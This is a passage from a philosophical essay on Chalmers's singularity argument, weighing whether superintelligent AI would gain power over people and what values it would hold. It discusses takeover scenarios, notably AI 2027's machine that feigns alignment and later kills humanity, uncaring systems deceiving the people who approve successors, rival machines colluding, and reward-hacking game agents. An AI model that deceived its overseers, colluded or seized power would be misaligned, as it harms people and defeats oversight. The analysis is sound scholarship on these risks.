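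There are two ways to defend the advantage premise against this arithmetic. First, a 21 per cent advantage may be enough, since a slightly better system might be able to sabotage its rival and then face no competition. Second, unaided people don't improve at all, so the leader's advantage over them rises to a hundredfold in either case. The outcome would then depend on the rival machines. If they stayed loyal to their owners, people would have help from systems nearly as intelligent as the leader. If the machines joined forces, people would lose that help, and the group could satisfy the advantage premise together.

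Few of the critics examine this part of Bostrom's case. Benthall provisionally accepts that a sufficiently intelligent system would determine the fate of the world, but argues that intelligence is unlikely to explode. Thorstad also mainly disputes the claims about growth, but he thinks that doubts about the singularity hypothesis should reduce our confidence in the superpowers too. Defenders would then have to show that superintelligent systems would be both able and motivated to cause an existential catastrophe, which he defines as the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential.

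This demand is a problem for anyone who combines Chalmers's cautious dates with a belief in takeover, because longer time frames make the amplification premise more plausible but the advantage premise less plausible. A rise to AI++ over several decades is easier to defend than one over several days. But Thorstad notes, and Bostrom acknowledges, that slower growth gives other projects more time to compete and people more time to learn and react.

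Thorstad also considers a 2021 argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which replaces the superpowers with more ordinary abilities such as hacking, earning money, social influence and getting access to weapons. Thorstad thinks this argument needs much more detailed support, because it isn't enough to show that machines could cause a financial disaster or misfire some weapons. He cites Ord's view that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

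That is a useful reminder of how hard it is to destroy humanity in a single blow. It is weaker evidence about a hostile machine, because a nuclear war ends when the missiles have landed, and the survivors can start to rebuild. A machine still running could go on attacking them or stop them from rebuilding. Still, Thorstad is right that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to argue for it. Chalmers doesn't need such an argument for his conclusion, which isn't about catastrophe, but he does need one for his separate remark that a powerful system with the wrong values would bring disaster.

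### Does intelligence bring power?

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the claim that systems far more capable than people will arrive soon from the claim that they will radically transform the world very shortly afterwards. Many people working on AI safety hold both, and Williams thinks it would be wrong to dismiss them. But the second claim needs its own argument, for the same reason that the claim about takeover does.

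The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known opponents of this view. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, whose large effects came slowly. They expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades, because new methods have to become products that people and companies then have to adopt. They describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than in 2025 but "control is primarily in the hands of people and organizations". A growing share of people's work would consist of controlling AI.

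Narayanan and Kapoor are forecasting the most typical outcome, and they deliberately stop before superintelligence, which they call incoherent as usually conceived. They don't claim that progress will end there, and they say they don't know what comes next. So they give little direct reason to think an AI++ would be weak if it existed. If they are right about incoherence, Chalmers's argument fails before the question of power comes up. He could reply with the version that uses G and H, but they could still dispute that design ability amplifies itself.

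In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will keep improving quickly, but criticise the belief that organisational and legal bottlenecks won't matter because superintelligence is "all powerful". They find this belief among both AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics. A superintelligence might discover drugs very quickly, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless people found better ways to test drugs and reformed the institutions that approve them.

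The example works well against predictions that AI will cure nearly every disease in a few years. It works less well against a takeover, because regulations and professional norms wouldn't slow down a machine that ignored them. Other bottlenecks would slow such a machine as much as they slow a law-abiding company. Factories take time to build, and until the machine has enough robots, it needs people to drive the lorries, repair the power lines and carry out its orders. If most of them refused, even a clever plan might fail.

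Kapoor and colleagues also report a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results. Gaining power is an extremely open-ended task, so this is some evidence that present systems would be bad at it. But these systems are well below AI++, and the gap could narrow.

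*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues the opposing case on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". A superintelligence is therefore brilliant at strategy by definition. This doesn't support the strategy premise, because we would still have to ask whether a self-amplifying design ability leads to superintelligence in this sense, which Chalmers treats as an open question.

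Bensinger and colleagues' historical evidence is more useful. They argue that once computers can do a task, they usually come to do it far better, faster and on a larger scale than people. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. This is a good reason to doubt that strategic skill has a natural limit near the human level. But a Go program can practise by playing millions of games against itself, whereas a simulated takeover would be only as good as the information that went into it.

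Benthall's analysis of prediction makes this difficulty more precise. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, by starting with better assumptions, or by getting better data. Benthall argues that a calculation can't be more accurate than a perfect one, that hardware limits speed, and that a system can't intelligently choose better starting assumptions without evidence. Data has no such limit, but a system has to interact with the world to get it. Benthall uses this to argue against an intelligence explosion, but it seems at least as relevant to power, because hacking and social manipulation depend partly on prediction. To predict how a general will react to a forged order, a machine needs a good deal of information about that general, and extra thinking can't replace all of it.

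The best answer to the objections about bottlenecks and missing data is that people may supply what the machine lacks. The forecast *AI 2027*, which the blogger Scott Alexander co-wrote, gives an example. Pinker (2026) describes its bleaker ending in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. In his account, a superintelligent AI waits until people appear to have solved the problem of aligning it with human values. It brings cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and great stability. It kills people with biological weapons and drones only later, when they are in the way of its factories and solar panels. Pinker is sceptical of such scenarios, while Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three.

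The story is far more specific than the evidence allows, and each detail makes it less likely to come true as written. But it exposes a weakness in the argument from bottlenecks. People in the story willingly give the machine factories, information and authority while it is useful to them, so it doesn't have to defeat the armies and institutions of a suspicious world. By the time anyone wants to resist, it already has much of what it would otherwise have had to seize. The advantage premise is much easier to satisfy in that situation. Chalmers's premises don't imply that people will hand over so much, and whether they do will depend more on their trust in the machines than on the machines' intelligence.

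## What the argument leaves open about the use of that power

Chalmers's premises concern only what intelligent systems can create, so inferring that an explosion would be good or bad requires an added premise about values. Suppose people build AI in 2040, AI+ in 2050 and AI++ in 2080. His premises and conclusion would be true whether the AI++ then ended disease and poverty or destroyed all sentient life.

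Chalmers doesn't add a premise about how that power would be used. He thinks an explosion could have both good and bad aspects, and declines to say which would outweigh the other. He writes that we don't know what the world would be like afterwards, and that even if we did, it would be hard to say how good it was.

### Good for whom?

Part of the difficulty is that a world can be good in two senses. Its agent-relative value is how good it is for a particular person and the people they care about. Its agent-neutral value is how good it is, from a relatively neutral standpoint, that the world exists. The end of poverty would be good in both senses. If machines replaced humanity altogether, that would plausibly be bad for us, but Chalmers sees a case that it would be good agent-neutrally, at least if more intelligent and complex lives have more objective value.

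He describes four possible places for humans in a world with AI+ or AI++, and judges them mainly from the standpoint of self-interest.

| Place | What it means | Chalmers's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No humans are left | Obviously undesirable |
| Isolation | Humans and machines have little or no contact, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world | Unattractive to many, because it ignores progress elsewhere |
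| Inferiority | Humans share a world with machines that surpass them | Perhaps unworkable, because the machines would be so much faster, and likely to make human lives less significant |
| Integration | Humans become superintelligent themselves | Much better than inferiority |

Inferiority might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything. But even those machines might be unable to consult us about important decisions. Conitzer compares consulting us to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner or a walk, but that doesn't help much with the larger question.

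Integration would require people to enhance their brains, or to emulate them on computers and enhance the emulations. Chalmers thinks they would probably have to give up their biological brains in the long run to keep pace with the machines. Whether they would survive this depends on whether an emulation of a person would still be that person. If enhancement were expensive, a few people might integrate while everyone else became inferior to them as well as to the machines.

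### Danaher's three theses

Debates about superintelligence often run together whether it will arrive, whether it will be hostile and whether anyone can prevent that. The academic John Danaher separates these questions. Danaher (2012), in *The Singularity – Overview and Framework*, distinguishes three theses:

- Explosion: there will be an intelligence explosion, in which each AI creates a more intelligent one up to some limit of intelligence or resources.
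- Unfriendliness: any AI+ or AI++ is highly likely to have goals opposed to ours, or to act against our goals.
- Inevitability: the creation of an unfriendly AI+ is unavoidable.

Chalmers argues only for something like the explosion thesis, and his version is weaker because it holds only if there are no defeaters. The other two theses could be true even without an explosion, since they concern AI+ as well as AI++.

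Separating the theses helps explain why people who agree about the explosion disagree about what to do. Someone who expects more intelligent machines to be friendlier has a reason to hurry, while someone who thinks unfriendly machines are likely but avoidable has a reason to work on avoiding them. Danaher also divides the inevitability thesis according to whether the unfriendly machine could achieve its goals, which keeps the question of its power separate from that of its motive.

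In 2012, Danaher gave AI+ a probability of about 0.75 and thought it would more likely than not have goals opposed to ours. He was most pessimistic about whether such an AI+ could be avoided, because he thought people would probably build any feasible technology that offers a strategic advantage and that they have incentives to create. This is a reason to expect AI+ whether friendly or not, but it makes an *unfriendly* AI+ hard to avoid only if friendly ones are much harder to build.

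The word "us" is also ambiguous. Danaher points out that enhanced people might have different values from ours and not mind, much as adults don't mind having lost some of their childhood values. A future that looks unfriendly to people now might therefore look fine to those who had integrated.

### Where a superintelligence's values would come from

Chalmers uses "values" broadly to cover goals, desires and preferences. He admits that describing an AI++ this way may be a kind of anthropomorphism, but he needs some way to discuss what it would try to do. In his account, its values depend mainly on how people make the early systems and on whether later generations keep those systems' values.

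Human-based AI, meaning enhanced humans or emulations of them, would probably start with the same basic values as the people it came from. Less basic values might change. For example, emulations that inherited a human concern for self-preservation might care more about emulations than other people do. Chalmers thinks this route is probably less risky because we at least understand the imperfections in human values. But an emulation of a cruel dictator would have human values too, and understanding them would not make it safe to give the emulation superhuman abilities.

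With other kinds of AI, designers have to decide which values to aim for. Chalmers suggests human survival and well-being, obedience to human commands, and things people value, such as peace and justice. A machine could want our values to be fulfilled, but it might then change them into ones that are easier to fulfil. Or it could value the same things directly, and might then compete with us for them.

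How values are instilled also matters. A programmer who builds a system on decision theory can write its values into a utility function, which scores each outcome by how good it is. But this is feasible only for very simple goals. Even "maximise paperclips" is hard to specify, as the philosopher Steve Petersen shows in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). He asks whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that nobody could ever use because the machine has turned all the paper and people into more paperclips. If a paperclip has to be potentially useful to count, the machine is much less dangerous.

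If a system learns its values, designers control them only indirectly, by choosing what to reward. Artificial evolution worries Chalmers more, because systems that evolved by maximising their own reproduction are not especially likely to defer to another species. Designers could select for helpful behaviour, but that would not guarantee a helpful motive.

### Would the values last?

Even if the first AI+ has good values, an AI++ many generations later might not. Chalmers gives the example of a crisis in which a system has to create a powerful successor to save the world and has no time to get the successor's values right. Systems could also give their successors the wrong values by mistake.

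We have some reason to expect machines to try to prevent this. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that a system is more likely to achieve its present final goals (those it pursues for their own sake) if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to protect them. He calls this "goal-content integrity" and lists exceptions. A system might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it enough to make deals, or simplify its goals to save memory.

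Machines must know how to preserve values as well as want to, as Salib's paper-clip example showed. A 90 per cent chance of preserving a value through all 49 generations of the earlier example would require a success rate of about 99.8 per cent at each step. But more intelligent designers may also be better at preserving values. If the chance of failure starts at 5 per cent and halves with each generation, the value has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting throughout, compared with about 8 per cent if the chance of failure stays at 5 per cent. So the early generations, which people have most influence over, might matter far more than the later ones.

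Some advocates of the singularity, including Yudkowsky, hope for AI whose designers can prove that it and all its successors will always have certain benign values. Chalmers thinks this ideal is worth aiming for, but that it would be optimistic to expect the first AI+ or AI++ to come with such a proof. Without one, he would make the first AI+ systems share our values as far as possible and let them work out how to pass those values on.

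### Is neutrality enough to end humanity?

A superintelligence could be dangerous without hating people. If it valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, Chalmers writes, "we cannot expect humans to survive in the long run."

He gives almost no argument for this, but one is easy to construct. People use land, energy and materials that a machine could use for research. If the machine gives no weight to human lives, even a tiny gain in knowledge is enough reason to take these things, unless the drawbacks of taking them outweigh the gain. Over a long enough period, the machine will probably find some use for nearly everything people need. This reasoning assumes that the machine is powerful enough to take what it wants, so all the doubts about power discussed earlier apply here too.

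The claim is also much less worrying if the machine cares about people even slightly. If keeping humanity comfortable takes a billionth of the resources the machine controls, and it values those resources in proportion to their quantity, it will keep people alive as long as it values human survival at more than a billionth of everything else it could achieve. A small amount of concern might therefore be enough to prevent extinction, but perhaps not to secure a good life, since the machine might decide that keeping a few thousand people in a reserve is enough.

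Chalmers thinks our chances would be "at best unclear" even if the machine cared about conscious life in general. If it could create a thousand happy digital minds with the energy that one person uses, it might prefer to replace us.

### Hume and Kant

So far, we have assumed that a superintelligence's makers set its values and that it then tries to keep them. This follows the philosopher David Hume, who thought that being rational doesn't commit anyone to particular values. Immanuel Kant thought instead that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. The two views therefore predict very different superintelligences.

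| View | What to expect of a superintelligence | What it means for the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Hume: values are independent of reason | It could have almost any values, however intelligent it is | The values they instil may last, whether good or bad |
| A general Kantian view: some values are more rational than others | It may reject its predecessors' values as irrational | They have less control, but the new values may be better |
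| Kant's own view: full rationality brings full morality | It will be "supermoral" as well as superintelligent, if intelligence goes with rationality | They can presumably expect it to be benign |

Chalmers leans towards Hume but says he can't be certain. He lists ways the Kantian prediction could fail rather than arguing for Hume directly. A system might be intelligent without being rational. Kant might have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality, and a brilliant engineer could lack it. Values could also depend on intelligence without becoming more moral.

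Chalmers gives his doubts about Hume in a footnote. He thinks it is certainly possible to build some systems, at least limited ones, in which goals are separate from reasoning. But he doesn't find it obvious that all AI will work this way, that human minds do, or that this is an effective way to build AI. This caution is sensible, because we can build a chess program with an arbitrary goal without knowing whether the same method would produce a system that can reason about everything, including its own goals.

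Kant's view implies that morality is one of the capacities that rise with intelligence, so an intelligence explosion would bring "a morality explosion". This seems plausible for skill at moral reasoning, which is a cognitive capacity. But being moral also requires acting on one's conclusions, and motivation isn't a capacity in the same sense, so a system might become much better at working out what it ought to do without becoming more inclined to do it.

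### Does "intelligence" keep one meaning?

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, a modern view similar to Hume's, holds that a system could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis could therefore be true even if Hume was wrong about reason, since a system might be excellent at planning and still lack whatever else full rationality requires.

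The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that this definition causes trouble when the thesis is part of an argument for danger. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct that argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI could realistically come about, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
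3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the first, they think it has to mean general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal a system already has. The conclusion doesn't follow if the meaning changes, and they argue that keeping one meaning throughout makes one of the premises false.

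Müller and Cannon's main example is a much improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. To be dangerous, it has to realise that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. Defenders of the argument suppose it can have these thoughts. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. People can step back from a game in this way, so a system with greater general intelligence should be able to as well.

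In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that a machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips could consider whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal without changing its own. It needs some standard for deciding, and its present standard is the number of paperclips, so it should nearly always keep its goal. It would switch for the sake of paperclips if, for example, a more powerful machine threatened to destroy all its paperclips unless it adopted the new goal, and offered to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did.

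This is a good answer to the charge of ambiguity, because a single, broad intelligence that serves a fixed goal can both plan widely and think about ethics. But Häggström admits that the reply is somewhat circular. It assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of this kind, which a Kantian would deny.

Müller and Cannon's objection does little to weaken Chalmers's own argument. Their first premise is that superintelligence would be out of human control, a claim his conclusion doesn't include. His version with G and H also avoids the word "intelligence". The objection matters more for his remark that a powerful system with the wrong values would bring disaster, because if the objection is right, such a system might not keep those values.

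### Would a superintelligence be moral?

Häggström thinks a superintelligence would be sure to act morally only if three controversial claims were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent that knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it.

Specialists are more sympathetic to parts of it. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has a reason or motive to do it.

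Dung argues that even a strong form of internalism would not protect us. Consider a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics but has no inclination to behave well. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but say that the professor's statements about right and wrong aren't genuine moral judgements. Similarly, if a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, internalism implies that it didn't really judge killing to be wrong, but that wouldn't prevent the killing. Chalmers's definition of intelligence strengthens this point because it counts only behaviour, so a machine can be superintelligent in his sense without making genuine judgements.

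Dung also finds some support for Hume's view in current AI. Engineers train many systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that the engineers specify. They can make a system very good at earning almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles indefinitely because it earned points. Dung takes the reward to determine the system's final goal. This seems doubtful, because in Salib's example an AI rewarded for opening chests apparently came to value keys. Still, both the game-playing systems and Salib's AI became skilled at pursuing something pointless. Dung leaves open whether the wide-ranging abilities of a superintelligence could also develop under any reward.

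Dung reports that the philosopher Peter Railton suspects that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other, so that a system with very general intelligence would be hard to build without ethical sensitivity. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a related objection, that separating intelligence from values is unrealistic because the two evolved together in living things. This is a reasonable ground for doubting that arbitrary goals are likely, but it gives little reason to expect kindness, since the values that evolved with animal intelligence serve the animal's own survival and growth.

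Petersen offers a more hopeful argument. Complex final goals are too detailed to program, so a superintelligence will have to learn them. But learning them requires a standard for judging them, and any such standard looks like a deeper final goal. Petersen answers that the system can aim for coherence among its beliefs and goals, as people do when they work out what they really want. In his view, this reasoning is "where ethics can get a foothold".

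Petersen uses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that coherence rules out some goals. A person cares about all future pain except pain on future Tuesdays, and so books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. When Tuesday comes, the person is horrified and wants to cancel. The philosopher Sharon Street adds that such a person might have to hire thugs to drag their future self to the hospital. Petersen argues that anyone whose goals conflict over time in this way is irrational even by Bostrom's standards, because they fail to protect their own goals.

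The example works only because the person's preferences change every week, whereas a machine that always wants paperclips has no such conflict. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Coherence may therefore exclude some bizarre goals while allowing terrible ones. In *Machines learning values* (2020), Petersen also lists the question of which values a machine ought to learn as a separate ethical problem.

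*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if there are objective moral truths, there is only "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about values, because it would still be unclear what those truths are and how anyone discovers them. Even an AI that acted on the moral truth might kill us. Häggström discusses Bostrom's example of a world where the right thing to do is to maximise pleasure. A moral superintelligence would then have strong reasons to turn matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very inefficient at this, so we would all die without anyone having made a moral mistake.

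Müller and Cannon doubt that we should call human extinction a "risk" if it is the ethically best outcome. But extinction could be best from an agent-neutral standpoint and still be a catastrophe for every person alive.

We might also fail to recognise moral progress. Chalmers wrote in 2012 that superintelligent systems will probably have philosophical insights we haven't anticipated. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) goes further and predicts that their ethics will diverge from ours and may become incomprehensible. If a superintelligence did something that seemed monstrous, we might then be unable to tell whether it understood morality better than we do or had gone wrong.

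### What does a willingness to build successors show?

One argument for expecting an AI+ to have bad values is that the range of possible minds is enormous and most of them have goals opposed to ours, so an AI+ probably will too. Danaher objects that this assumes all possible minds are equally likely. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't support that assumption, because it concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, criticizes people for defending the thesis as a claim about possibility and then using it as a claim about likelihood.

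Chalmers's argument gives a reason to reject the assumption. An explosion happens only if, at every step, someone wants the next system built. The systems it produces would therefore come from builders who had this motive, or whose owners did. This may or may not tell us anything about how those systems would treat people.

It might be reassuring if people decided which systems to develop. They would presumably want useful, obedient systems and abandon designs that frightened them, especially if they followed Chalmers's plan for a cautious explosion. After many generations of this selection, the systems would be very different from a random sample of possible minds.

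An intelligence explosion would be more worrying if the machines' own goals drove it. A machine with a modest goal, such as keeping one building warm, has little use for a successor a hundred times more intelligent, but a machine with an unlimited goal, such as discovering as much as possible, has much more reason to build one. It also has a use for unlimited energy and materials. Chalmers's argument about neutrality implies that this combination is dangerous for people unless the machine also cares about them.

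If self-improvement helps with almost any goal, as is usually thought, then a machine's willingness to build successors tells us little about its ultimate goals. A machine devoted to human health and one devoted to making paperclips might both build more capable successors. Chalmers's own worst case, a "singularity bomb", also fully meets the motivational condition for an explosion. It is an AI+ whose main goal is to destroy the planet or some population, and which creates ever more intelligent systems with the same values until one of them succeeds.

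An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on who decides. This example assumes that one in five of the AI+ systems engineers might build would care about people. For each of three cases, the table shows what share of the systems that go on to build successors would care about people.

| Who decides whether a system builds a successor | Caring systems that go on | Uncaring systems that go on | Share of builders that care |
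|---|---|---|---|
| The systems, with caring ones slightly more hesitant | 50% | 60% | 17% |
| People who can usually recognise an uncaring system | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| People whom most uncaring systems deceive | 90% | 80% | 22% |

In this example, willingness alone slightly lowers the starting figure of 20 per cent, because a machine that cares about people may worry about what its successor would do to them. Human approval helps a great deal if people can detect bad motives, but otherwise it hardly helps. An obedient system, however, is only as safe as the person who gives it orders. A government that wanted to destroy an enemy might approve a system that everyone else should fear.

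The argument requires the builder of an AI++, or someone directing that builder, to want it built, but it doesn't require the AI++ to want a successor or to share its builder's values. If something goes wrong in building the AI++, we may be able to infer very little about the system that ends up with the power from the motives behind the earlier steps.
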